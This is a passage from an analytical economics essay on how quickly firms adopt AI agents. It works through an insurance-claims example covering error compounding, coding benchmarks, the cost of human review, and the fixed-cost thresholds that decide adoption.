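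Repetition helps with random failures. If the insurer runs the erratic agent three times on each claim and takes the majority decision, success rises from 90 to 97 percent. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists these models, Anthropic's most capable, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the insurer would pay $1.84 to run a routine claim once and $5.53 to run it three times, which is still less than the cost of a clerk's time. Repetition wouldn't help the agent that can't read handwritten invoices, because it would give the same wrong answer on every run.

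*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measured how consistently AI models answer 544 questions that most people find easy, written in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. The weaker models did far worse, and one of them had a rate of succeeding at least once in a group that was 80 percentage points higher than its rate of succeeding consistently.

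Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, so the models should fail less often on ordinary questions. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with it than with text. An insurer would therefore have more reason to worry about an agent misreading hail damage in a photograph than misreading a letter.

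### Twenty steps in a row

Small error rates matter more when one decision depends on many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. An agent that is right 99 percent of the time on each step would therefore complete a complicated claim with 20 steps without a mistake 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). At 99.9 percent per step, that rises to 98 percent. Out of 1,000 such claims, the less accurate agent would get about 180 wrong and the more accurate one about 20.

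This calculation assumes that errors are independent. Without that assumption, the less accurate agent could complete anywhere from 80 to 99 percent of claims correctly. It would complete 80 percent if no claim contained more than one error, and 99 percent if all the errors fell in the same 1 percent of claims, perhaps those with illegible documents.

An agent can also check its own work. The table assumes it repairs some of its errors before the next step.

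| Success per step before repair | Share of errors repaired | All 20 steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 82% |
| 99% | Half | 90% |
| 99% | Nine in ten | 98% |
| 99.9% | None | 98% |

Repairing nine errors in ten is as good as making a tenth as many, but it is difficult because the agent first has to notice the error. A programmer's agent can run the program and see it fail, but a claims agent that misreads an exclusion in a policy gets no such signal. If the same model does the checking, it may misread the exclusion again. Checking can also introduce errors. If the agent repairs nine errors in ten but spoils one correct step in 500, the success rate for the whole claim drops from 98 to about 94 percent. Some mistakes, such as a payment to a fraudster, can't be undone even if the agent notices them a minute later.

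The results from Mertens and colleagues are a reason not to apply the formula to every long task. They found a success rate of 63 percent on one-hour tasks and 57 percent on ten-hour tasks. If a ten-hour task were ten one-hour tasks in a row, the second figure would be about 1 percent. They interpret this to mean that longer tasks in most occupations do not contain many more steps where one mistake ruins the whole task. But the models in their study wrote a short answer in one go. An agent that spends hours opening files, sending messages and making payments has many more chances to make such a mistake.

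### Tests closer to the workplace

Software has the best tests of whether an employer would accept an agent's work. A shared program usually has maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into it. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a set of coding tasks from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 maintainers of open-source programs built the tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and wrote the grading criteria. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. Other solutions get a weighted score for the remaining criteria they meet.

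The best models score a little under half on FrontierCode. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 percent. In November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1 percent for Fable 5.2. These scores are not merge rates. They also differ from the pass rate, which Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* defines, for the original version of the benchmark, as the share of solutions that clear every blocking criterion. A solution can pass and still lose marks, so the pass rate must be at least as high as the score.

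The low scores come partly from requirements that the instructions leave out. A user may report a bug in one part of a program when a similar part nearby has the same bug. FrontierCode requires the agent to find and fix both, as a careful engineer would, while many other coding tests state everything the solution must do. The second version of FrontierCode also uses larger tasks than the first, and it shows bigger differences between models that had looked similar. Opus 5.5 led Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 7 percentage points on the earlier version and by 19 on the new one. An insurer using an easy test to choose between two agents could miss a difference of that size.

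FrontierCode's standard may be stricter than the one the projects applied to human programmers. In 80 percent of the tasks, the reference solution that Cognition uses for grading differs from the change people originally made, in many cases because reviewers had found flaws in the original. Fable 5.2's half marks therefore don't show that it is half as good as an engineer.

Agents also fall short in tests on private work. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks in code licensed from real companies, where an agent has to work out each company's own rules for things like billing and tax. The best of the eight combinations of model and software, which used Fable 5.1, completed 38.8 percent of its attempts, though ten tasks are too few to give a precise figure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tried six models on tasks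 from the organisation's own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, including the two models with the highest scores on its general index of AI ability. Hong's result shows that a model can lead on general tests and still fall short at a particular employer, though one employer's judgment can't settle how agents would do elsewhere.

### What slow uptake would prove

If an agent matches people in tests but firms are slow to use it, the reason could be the agent's limitations or the firms themselves. Dwarkesh Patel thinks it is the agent's limitations, and he calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", an excuse for not admitting what the models can't do. He points out that skilled immigrants quickly become useful in new firms without the economy reorganising around them. He expects an agent that could do the same work to spread even faster, because it has the advantage of being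 copyable.

Patel thinks AI models lack the ability to learn company-specific skills. He gives the example of a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel answers that nobody would find it worthwhile to build a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task. A person learns each task from a few corrections.

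Patel's comparison with hiring is less clear-cut than it looks, because firms have spent generations working out how to bring in people and most have had only a few years to do the same for agents. For employees, firms have contracts, probation periods, training courses and managers, and courts know who is responsible when an employee makes a mistake. A new employee may also be of little use for months, and firms might not give an agent that long to become useful.

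Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the case for the firms' side in an early 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, though not instantly. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It is easy for a developer to install, but individual developers and start-ups adopt such products many months before large companies do. In a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve the product, senior managers have to justify the expense, and someone has to plan how thousands of developers will start using it.

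Since the product is the same for everyone, this is good evidence that procedures cause some of the delay. It doesn't show that they cause all of it, because large companies also tend to have older, more tangled programs, and an agent may work less well on them. Amodei has a commercial interest in the view that his company's models are ready and customers are catching up. But he also told Patel, who agrees, that the models were not yet at the level of human workers in general and needed to operate computers more reliably before firms could use them for some jobs.

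Patel and Amodei disagree more sharply about learning on the job. Patel said he had tried for years to hand over text tasks to AI models, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, and still hired people for them. A model might score seven out of ten on a task, he said, but he couldn't help it improve as he could an employee. Amodei replied that users of coding agents rarely complain about this, because the agent learns what it needs by reading the existing program. Patel objected that a program is an unusually complete written record, and that few other jobs have one. Amodei thought broad training and a longer working memory might be enough for most of the economic effect. He guessed that within one to three years an AI system would match a video editor who had worked for Patel for six months.

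Claims work falls between programming and video editing in how much of it is written down. The policies and decisions are on file, but many of the reasons are not. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, emphasises this unwritten knowledge. The clerks in one office may know that a certain garage inflates its estimates, or that the manager lets loyal customers file a week late, although the manual forbids it. An agent that follows the manual exactly would make decisions the office considers wrong. Patel could call this a missing ability, since a new clerk would learn the customs in time, but a manager could equally call it a failure to write them down.

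The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread only as fast as people and institutions adapt to it. Firms have to redesign work around it, workers have to learn it, and regulators and customers have to come to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will take decades, as it did for electricity and other general-purpose technologies. They and Amodei both point to obstacles outside the model, but they disagree greatly about how long those obstacles will last.

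### How to tell the explanations apart

The most useful evidence would come from firms that have the same agent and the same task but different approval procedures. Suppose the claims vendor with 600 customers releases one version of an agent to all of them on the same day. At some firms a claims manager can switch it on, while at others four departments have to approve it. If the agent's abilities limit its use, both groups should give it a similar share of claims once they have tried it, and that share should jump when the vendor installs a better model. If approvals limit its use, the firms with simple procedures should be far ahead after six months, and a better model should make little difference to the others.

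Narayanan and Kapoor's view becomes more plausible if even the firms with simple procedures are slow to adopt the agent, although it does well on their claims. The delay would then have to come from something those firms share, such as regulation, customers' distrust or the time it takes to reorganise work. The view becomes less plausible if most of the 600 firms give the agent most of their claims within a year or two.

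Comparing firms that approve quickly with firms that approve slowly could mislead, because the quicker firms may also have simpler claims or better records. Following the same firm before and after it shortens its approval process would be more convincing. The vendor could also run the agent on past claims from every firm, without letting it pay anyone. If the agent was accurate on a firm's claims but the firm rarely used it, that would suggest the firm's procedures were limiting its use.

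If the agent's accuracy is low, comparing it with a newly hired clerk could help the insurer distinguish between Patel's and Mollick's explanations. The insurer would give the clerk the same files and written instructions as the agent. If the clerk makes the same mistakes, the instructions are probably incomplete, and writing down the office's customs should improve the agent's decisions without any change to the model. If the clerk does well from the start, the agent lacks an ability that the parity test failed to measure. The insurer could then give both the same corrections for six months and repeat the comparison. If only the clerk had improved, the difference would be the on-the-job learning that Patel considers essential.

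## The rest of the job and the time people spend checking

Even if an agent gets every routine claim right, it takes over only half of a clerk's job. The clerk still has to talk to customers, settle disputes and deal with unusual claims. Someone may also have to check the agent's decisions, which is new work.

### Half a job

A clerk in the claims example works 2,000 hours a year and handles 3,000 routine cases. That comes to 40 minutes a case, with 20 for the routine check and 20 for everything else. Suppose the other work, such as phone calls, grows in proportion to the number of cases. Even if the agent reduced the time for the routine check to zero, the clerk could handle at most 6,000 cases a year, twice as many as now.

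In general, if a task fills a fraction f of a job, and the agent cuts the human time it takes to a fraction r of what it was, output per worker is multiplied by

1 / (1 − f + f × r)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. In the claims example, f is 0.5. If a clerk spends two minutes reviewing each decision instead of 20 minutes making it, r is 0.1 and output rises to about 1.8 times its original level.

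| Human time on the routine check | Total human time per case | Cases per clerk per year | Output compared with no agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes (no agent) | 40 minutes | 3,000 | 1.0 |
| 10 minutes of review | 30 minutes | 4,000 | 1.3 |
| 5 minutes of review | 25 minutes | 4,800 | 1.6 |
| 2 minutes of review | 22 minutes | 5,450 | 1.8 |
| None | 20 minutes | 6,000 | 2.0 |

Two minutes may be optimistic. A clerk who has to reread the whole file to judge a decision saves hardly any time.

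Review reduces the productivity gain more when an agent can do almost all of a job. Fortune (2026) quoted Dario Amodei describing a job in which people do only the last 10 percent of the work. In his description, that part expands to fill their whole day, and they become ten times as productive. The formula gives the same answer when f is 0.9 and review takes no time. But if reviewing the agent's work takes a tenth as long as people once took to do it, the gain drops from 10 times to 5.3. In the claims example, the same proportion of review lowers the gain only from 2 times to 1.8.

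### When one weak step spoils the product

Amdahl's law treats tasks as separate blocks of time, but the quality of one task often affects the value of the others. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a model around this idea. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If making a product takes n steps with qualities q₁ to qₙ, its value is proportional to

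q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If any part of the job fails completely, the result is worthless. For example, an insurer that decides a claim correctly but pays the wrong person has not settled the claim.

Suppose clerks decide 90 percent of claims correctly and explain 90 percent of decisions properly to the customer. If the two are independent, both steps go well for 81 percent of claims. Training that raised the share of good explanations to 95 percent would add 135 such claims a year per clerk. Now suppose an agent makes the decisions and gets 99 percent right, and each clerk spends two minutes reviewing each case and handles 1.8 times as many claims as before. The same training would then add 270. The clerk's remaining task is more valuable because fewer good explanations accompany wrong decisions and because each clerk deals with more customers. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes a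 2015 passage in which the economist David Autor makes the general point that when machines improve some steps of a process, the remaining human steps gain value.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, applied Kremer's model to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among n tasks. The economist Alex Imas's newsletter works through the algebra in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* The quality of each task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. A machine can take over k of the tasks and do each with quality θ, which leaves the worker more time for the rest. If q is the quality the worker achieved before, output rises when

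θ/q > [(n − k)/n]^((n − k)/k)

With two tasks and one machine, the right-hand side is one half. Output rises even if the machine does its task only a little more than half as well as the worker did, because the worker now has twice as long for the other task. This depends heavily on assuming that twice the time gives twice the quality. A clerk who spends 40 minutes on a phone call instead of 20 won't settle the dispute twice as well. Also, no insurer would accept an agent that decided claims half as well as its clerks.

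A more robust conclusion is that automation may come in jumps even if machines improve smoothly. Imas's newsletter gives the example of a firm that could spend $10 million to automate one task. If the job has 19 other tasks that still need a person, the firm keeps the worker. If this is the last task that needs a person, the firm saves the whole wage. A reader commenting on the article infers that such workers would become more and more valuable, then suddenly stop being valuable.

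In the claims example, cutting human time from 40 minutes a case to 20 doubles output per clerk, and cutting it from 20 to two raises output another tenfold. Once human time reaches zero, the number of clerks no longer limits the number of claims. Removing the last two minutes saves only a dollar a case in wages, the same as removing any other two minutes. The extra gain comes from eliminating constraints like office hours, shift planning and the wait for a free clerk, which an insurer can do only when nobody is left in the process.

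Review can cause jumps too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work in which a person checks the AI's output only at the end of an unbroken run of AI steps, called a chain. Suppose an insurer's agent reads the file, a clerk checks the policy and the agent calculates the payment. The clerk has to review the agent's reading before using it, and someone has to review the payment at the end. If the agent also checks the policy, one review at the end is enough. The insurer may therefore give the agent the policy check even if the clerk is better at it. Each added step raises the chance of an error in the chain, so long chains become worthwhile only when the agent is reliable enough. Several steps may then switch to the agent at once.

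Demirer and colleagues found that the steps AI performs tend to be next to each other. When they compared similar steps across workflows, AI was more likely to do the step where it also did the neighbouring ones. AI did a smaller share of the work when the steps suited to it were scattered. The results agreed across two datasets, one in which a language model had ordered the steps and one that used sequences written down by practitioners. These patterns fit the model, but they don't show any firm switching abruptly.

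Some human steps may last. *Workflows and Automation* points out that doing one task can make a worker better at related ones. A clerk who never checks routine claims may get worse at recognising odd ones, so the insurer may leave some routine work with people even though the agent could do it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that the last improvements in an AI system's performance are disproportionately expensive, so partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement even in the long run.

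### Epoch AI's argument from the pandemic

Epoch AI is much more optimistic about the economy as a whole. It had GPT-4o label the job tasks in the US Department of Labor's catalogue by whether a person could do them from home with a computer, and about 34 percent qualified. But only 13 percent of occupations had top five tasks that could all be done remotely, so most jobs would keep some important in-person work after agents had taken over the rest.

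Epoch AI nonetheless argues that this remaining work would not be a major bottleneck, based mainly on evidence from the Covid-19 pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers switched to working from home, yet the economy shrank by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Much of that fall may have come from the millions of people who stopped working altogether.

The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If σ is below 1, the scarcity of in-person work holds back output as remote work gets cheap. If σ is well above 1, the economy can largely avoid this limit by using remote work instead. Epoch AI's fit to the pandemic data gave 12.9, though it warned readers not to trust the exact figure.

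The pandemic is weak evidence for a high σ. People who went home kept doing their own jobs, and many nurses, drivers and warehouse workers carried on in person. So the economy never had to absorb a hundred times as much remote work with the same amount of in-person work, which is the change Epoch AI wants to predict. Output would also have held up if many office tasks could already be done from home. Epoch AI raises this explanation and replies that agents could then automate even more work, so the total gain would still be large. That may be right about the size of the economy, but it leaves open whether the remaining tasks would be a bottleneck.

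Epoch AI also considers a pessimistic case, with σ at 0.5, and finds that the economy could still double. Under its formula, unlimited remote work with the same number of in-person workers could raise output to at most 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times its old level. To get close to double, Epoch AI assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move into in-person jobs. Economists haven't settled which case is more realistic, but *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) generally assumes that σ is below 1.

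Substitution is probably harder within one firm's procedures than in the economy at large. Consumers can buy more of whatever becomes cheap, but an insurer can't replace a call to an upset customer with a hundred extra policy checks. Firms can sometimes redesign a step, though, as they showed in the pandemic. Doctors replaced in-person visits with video calls, perhaps with some loss of quality that the official statistics missed. An insurer could ask customers to film their damaged roofs instead of sending an inspector, and an AI agent could examine the video.

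### Review as a queue

Unlike the rest of the clerk's job, reviewing the agent's work takes more time as the agent does more of it. The average claims firm receives about 1,200 routine claims per working day. At two minutes each, checking them all takes 40 hours a day, the work of five full-time people. If one of the five is away, the other four can check only 960 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 240. After four weeks it reaches 4,800, which is four days' worth of claims, even if the agent decides each one within minutes.

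If a hailstorm tripled a month's claims, the firm would need about ten extra reviewers rather than 100 extra clerks, but it would still have to find those reviewers at short notice.

Queues also form when reviewers can keep up on average, because claims arrive unevenly. In the simplest textbook model, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average wait is

wait = review time × u / (1 − u)

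where u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With two-minute reviews, a claim waits 8 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy 80 percent of the time, 38 minutes at 95 percent and more than three hours at 99 percent. An insurer that wants quick answers has to pay for reviewers who are sometimes idle.

Adding reviewers helps only if they can judge the work. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), the Anthropic economist Peter McCrory says that the value of Claude's research depends on how well the user can evaluate it, and that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks. An insurer would therefore need its best clerks to review the hardest claims. Experts can also hand over more work at a time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found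 that Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the agents that Anthropic's employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. They concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80 percent of the time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person.

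The six-to-one ratio compares hours, so it doesn't mean that agents did six times as much work as people. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, the agent hours include those of all the helper agents a session starts. An employee with ten agents running at once adds ten agent hours in an hour. For human hours, the researchers multiplied the number of employees by 40 hours a week.

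Wilmers and colleagues also estimated that non-technical employees, reading 250 words a minute, would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the weekly figures by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research. A week has 168 hours, so engineers must leave most of what their agents write unread. Much of it is presumably code and working notes that nobody would want to read in full, so total reading time is a poor guide to how much review is necessary.

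The 80 percent figure is also less of a problem than it sounds, because a waiting agent uses no tokens, whereas an idle clerk still draws a salary. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Output rose despite the waiting. According to Park, the average engineer was committing 5.1 times as many code changes as in December 2025.

Agents can spend a lot of time waiting even when no people are involved. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) reports timings from a night in which agents built 11 features for a phone app. One agent approved the plans and two others reviewed each feature, yet the model was working for only 26 percent of the 14.6 hours. The rest included time for building the app and running tests. Blahunka changed the setup and got twice as many features from the next run. When people are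 removed from a process, slow software may become the next bottleneck, though software is often easier to speed up than people are.

Anthropic's employees have responded to the large volume of output by building tools to manage it, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". Meta-work rose from 10 to 22 percent of Claude sessions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) presents this as 22 percent of employees' time, but the researchers classified chat summaries and did not measure hours. It is also hard to decide which agent to answer first. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared the agents to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. Claims reviewers would have the same trouble if an agent flagged a missing postcode as urgently as a suspected fraud.

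Anthropic is an unusual firm studying its own product. Its staff know the agents better than almost anyone, and the company tripled in size within a year, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of AI. It didn't publish the raw data. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. An ordinary insurer would be less skilled at managing agents, but a routine claim decision is also much quicker to check than new software.

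Park reports that code written by agents was no more likely to be deleted or reversed later than code the same employees had written themselves. This seems to suggest that people could check less, but if employees check agents' code before adding it to the program, the finding may instead show that review works.

### Ways to check less

An insurer could shorten the queue by having people look at fewer claims. The table compares several methods for an average firm whose agent gets 1 percent of its 300,000 claims a year wrong, or 3,000. It assumes that a review takes two minutes and that people spot every error in the claims they see. The automatic checks catch a third of all errors and wrongly stop 1 percent of correct decisions. The second agent catches 90 percent of the errors it can notice and wrongly disputes 2 percent of correct decisions. A person reviews every claim that the checks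 or the second agent flag.

| Method | Human review per year | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks every claim | 10,000 hours | 0 |
| A person checks a random 5 percent | 500 hours | 2,850 |
| Automatic checks | 132 hours | 2,000 |
| Second agent that can notice any error | 288 hours | 300 |
| Second agent that shares half the first one's errors | 243 hours | 1,650 |

Checking a random sample of claims shows the insurer how often the agent is wrong, but it corrects very few mistakes. It can also be slow to reveal a new fault. If the fault affects one claim in 1,000, a 5 percent sample will take about 17 working days on average to include an affected claim, and by then the agent will have made the mistake about 20 times. The insurer could check every large claim and sample only the small ones. That would catch the most expensive single errors, but not a fault that makes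 the agent slightly overpay thousands of small claims.

Automatic checks are ordinary programs that apply fixed rules. They can confirm that the policy was in force, that the payment is within its limit and that the insurer hasn't already paid the same invoice. They take almost no time, and their accuracy doesn't decline with repetition. But they catch only the kinds of mistake that someone wrote a rule for, and they can't detect whether the agent misunderstood an exclusion or mistook old dents for hail damage.

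A second agent can judge such things, and it should share fewer errors with the first if it runs on another developer's model. Blahunka had both a Claude agent and an OpenAI model review each feature. But even two very different models will miss problems that depend on information outside the file.

Human reviewers miss things too, so the zero in the table's first row is unrealistic. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* describes an experiment with 758 consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. On work beyond the model's abilities, those with GPT-4 did 19 percentage points worse than those without it, apparently because they relied on its confident wrong answers. A clerk who has just approved 99 correct decisions may approve the hundredth without checking it carefully. The insurer can measure this by slipping deliberately wrong decisions into the queue and counting how many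 the reviewers catch.

Breast-cancer screening offers the best evidence that an organisation can safely cut back on checking. Imas summarises a Swedish trial by Gommers and colleagues (2026) with 105,934 women. For half the women, two radiologists read each scan, as is normal. For the other half, AI helped decide which scans needed a second radiologist, and the number of readings fell by 44 percent. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group, compared with 262 in the normal group, without raising more false alarms. Between screenings, 82 cancers came to light in the AI group and 93 in the normal group. That difference may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that radiologists missed more cancers when using AI.

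A radiologist still looked at every scan. The number of readings per woman fell from about two to slightly more than one, so the trial supports dropping the second human check but not the last one. The researchers also had to wait for later cancers to appear before counting what the screening had missed. An insurer that stopped checking most of its claims would likewise have to wait for customers' disputes to learn whether the change was safe.

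## What makes a firm adopt: costs, rivals and new firms

Once an insurer knows how much review the agent needs, it can work out whether the agent is worth buying. The agent saves clerks' time on every case, but the insurer pays for tokens, review and any extra mistakes. The insurer also pays a fixed cost before the agent handles its first case, mainly to connect the agent to the firm's systems and test it there.

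### The adoption condition

A firm gains by adopting if

cases per year × (human cost − agent cost − review − expected loss from extra errors) × years ≥ fixed cost

where "years" is how long the firm is willing to wait to get its money back. Suppose a routine claim takes $10 of a clerk's time, or $0.50 of tokens plus $1 of review. The agent makes one more error per 100 cases than a clerk would, and each extra error costs $200, which adds $2 to the average case. The firm then saves 10 − 0.50 − 1 − 2 = $6.50 a case.

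The average claims firm, with 100 clerks and 300,000 cases, would save $1.95 million a year and recover a fixed cost of $500,000 in three months. A firm with five clerks would save $97,500 a year and need about five years to recover the same cost, which is a long time to rely on one piece of AI software. If the fixed cost were $50,000, the small firm would recover it in six months.

Errors affect the firm's saving more than token prices do. Halving the token price would add 25 cents to the saving, while halving the number of extra errors would add a dollar. If each extra error cost $850 instead of $200, the firm would save nothing.

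Businesses that already use AI seem to reason this way. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that among businesses using Claude through Anthropic's API, the most common tasks tended to cost more than rarer ones, and price had only a weak effect on use. But the data cover only paying customers, so they can't show how many firms stayed away because of price.

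The condition also assumes that the firm can turn the clerks' freed time into money. At the average firm, the agent would free as much time as 50 full-time clerks work. A firm that doesn't want to lay anyone off could move cases to the agent only as clerks leave. If a fifth of its clerks leave each year, it would take about 14 months to recover the $500,000, instead of three. A growing firm could recover it sooner by giving the remaining clerks more work.

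### Why large firms adopt first

Suppose every claims firm wants its money back within two years. Each clerk's routine cases would save 3,000 × $6.50 × 2 = $39,000 in that time, so the smallest firm that gains by adopting has

break-even number of clerks = fixed cost / $39,000

The table applies this to an industry where firms average 100 clerks but half have fewer than 64. It assumes that every firm above the break-even size adopts the agent and uses it for all routine cases.

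| Fixed cost per firm | Break-even size | Share of firms that adopt | Share of the industry's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 256 clerks | 6% | 30% |
| $5 million | 128 clerks | 20% | 55% |
| $2 million | 51 clerks | 61% | 88% |
| $1 million | 26 clerks | 86% | 98% |
| $500,000 | 13 clerks | 96% | over 99% |

The agent can reach majority use when only a fifth of firms have adopted it, because the largest firms handle most of the cases.

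If the fixed cost falls steadily, adoption follows an S-shaped curve. The economic historian Paul David explains why in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (2003). Let *m* be the median firm size and *z* the break-even size. For a common type of size distribution, the odds that a firm is large enough to adopt are

a/(1 − a) = (m/z)^γ

where *a* is the share of firms that adopt and γ (gamma) is higher when firms are more alike in size. If the break-even size shrinks at a constant rate λ (lambda), so that z = z₀e^(−λt), then

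ln[a/(1 − a)] = γλt + constant

This is the logistic curve again, with κ = γλ. The table uses γ = 2, so if the fixed cost halves every year (λ = 0.69), κ is 1.39 and the 10–90 time is 3.2 years.

Every firm in this model knows about the technology and decides for itself whether to adopt it. Those that haven't adopted are right not to, because they are too small to profit from it. David points out that you can't tell how profitable the technology is from the slope of such an adoption curve. Telling small firms about the agent's benefits wouldn't make them adopt it, but reducing their fixed cost would.

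David developed the idea while studying the mechanical reaper, which American farmers adopted slowly before the Civil War. A reaper cost the same however much grain a farmer grew, so the farmers who grew the most bought it first. Those with smaller farms followed once the reaper had become cheaper relative to harvest workers' wages and its inventor, Cyrus McCormick, had improved the design. Hall (2004) adds in *Innovation and Diffusion* that the reaper spread more slowly in Britain, partly because hedgerows divided the farmland into small fields.

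For adoption to rise from 10 to 90 percent of the claims firms, the break-even size must fall ninefold, from 191 clerks to 21. Gradual improvement is unlikely to achieve that within months, but a supplier could by doing the set-up work once for many firms. Suppose a software vendor spends $20 million connecting an agent to the claims system that 600 firms use. That is about $33,000 per firm, compared with $500,000 if each firm built its own connection. Firms would still need time to sign contracts and test the agent, but hardly any would be too small to adopt it.

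### The computer vision study

The best-known estimate of how much fixed costs matter is for computer vision, software that interprets images. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, identified 414 tasks in American businesses that the software might do, such as inspecting products for damage. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate the work had to be. Then they estimated the cost of a system that accurate and compared it with five years of pay for the same work.

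Their model has three kinds of cost:

- Engineering costs $1.765 million to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it, whatever the task.
- Data and training cost more when the task is complicated or requires high accuracy.
- Running the system costs more when there is more work, but this is usually a small part of the total.

In one example, a bakery employs five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far too little to pay for the system.

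Svanberg and colleagues found that businesses would gain by automating only 23 percent of vision work, measured by pay. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. The overall share rose to 49 percent for a "bare-bones" system with free data and computing, which costs $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain. It was 88 percent if a single system did each task for the whole country at the original cost.

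The engineering costs are uncertain because they come from one case study of a forecasting project. But when Svanberg and colleagues changed their cost assumptions one at a time, the share never rose above 33 percent. Sharing a system made much more difference than cutting its cost somewhat.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a later study by some of the same researchers, also allowed firms to automate part of a task. It found that 10.8 percent of the work was worth automating if each firm built its own system, 96.7 percent if each industry group shared one, and 99.6 percent if the whole economy did. Sharing within an industry group therefore provided nearly all the benefit of sharing across the economy. The two studies model costs differently, so the lower figure for single firms doesn't mean automation had become less attractive.

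Svanberg and colleagues expected shared systems to spread slowly because suppliers would have to persuade many separate firms to join, and some firms would refuse to share their data. In their simulations, automation took decades if the scale of shared systems grew by 5 percent a year, but much of it happened within a decade at 20 percent. They thought falling costs would probably do more than sharing to spread automation.

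### What general-purpose agents have changed

Suppliers now sell the same general model to every industry, so an insurer doesn't have to train its own or wait for other insurers to join a shared platform. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general models would fully replace specialised ones. Their example was a manufacturer that wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs, although no general model would have been trained on those parts. An agent can now look such parts up in the firm's catalogue, though it may still misread the photograph.

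Some of the fixed cost remains. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a later summary of the research, describes the expensive customisation needed to turn a general model into a useful product for a particular firm. An insurer connecting a ready-made agent probably faces costs closest to the bare-bones estimate. At those costs, a claims firm would need about 11 clerks to recover its money in two years. It would need 58 if it paid the full engineering costs of a custom-built system.

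A firm may also delay adoption because general models are not yet accurate enough for its work. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* that it must then either pay to build its own system or wait for a general one to improve.

Large firms are more likely to use AI. Yu and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey from spring 2026 in which about 35 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with about 20 percent of all firms. This fits the break-even model, but large firms also have more departments, and AI use in any one of them could make the whole firm count as a user. Among the very large companies in the S&P 500, Yu and colleagues found that those with more employees had adopted AI more deeply only in the technology sector. The model would predict this if nearly all of these companies were already above the break-even size.

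### Reasons to wait

A firm that would profit from adopting today might profit more by adopting next year. Hall writes that firms choose between adopting now and deferring the decision. Much of the cost is sunk, meaning the firm can't recover it if it changes its mind, so waiting has value when the benefits are uncertain.

David gives a rule for when to stop waiting if the fixed cost is falling. By waiting another year, a firm loses a year's savings, but it avoids a year's interest on the fixed cost and pays a lower price at the end. It should adopt when

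yearly saving ≥ (r + λ) × fixed cost

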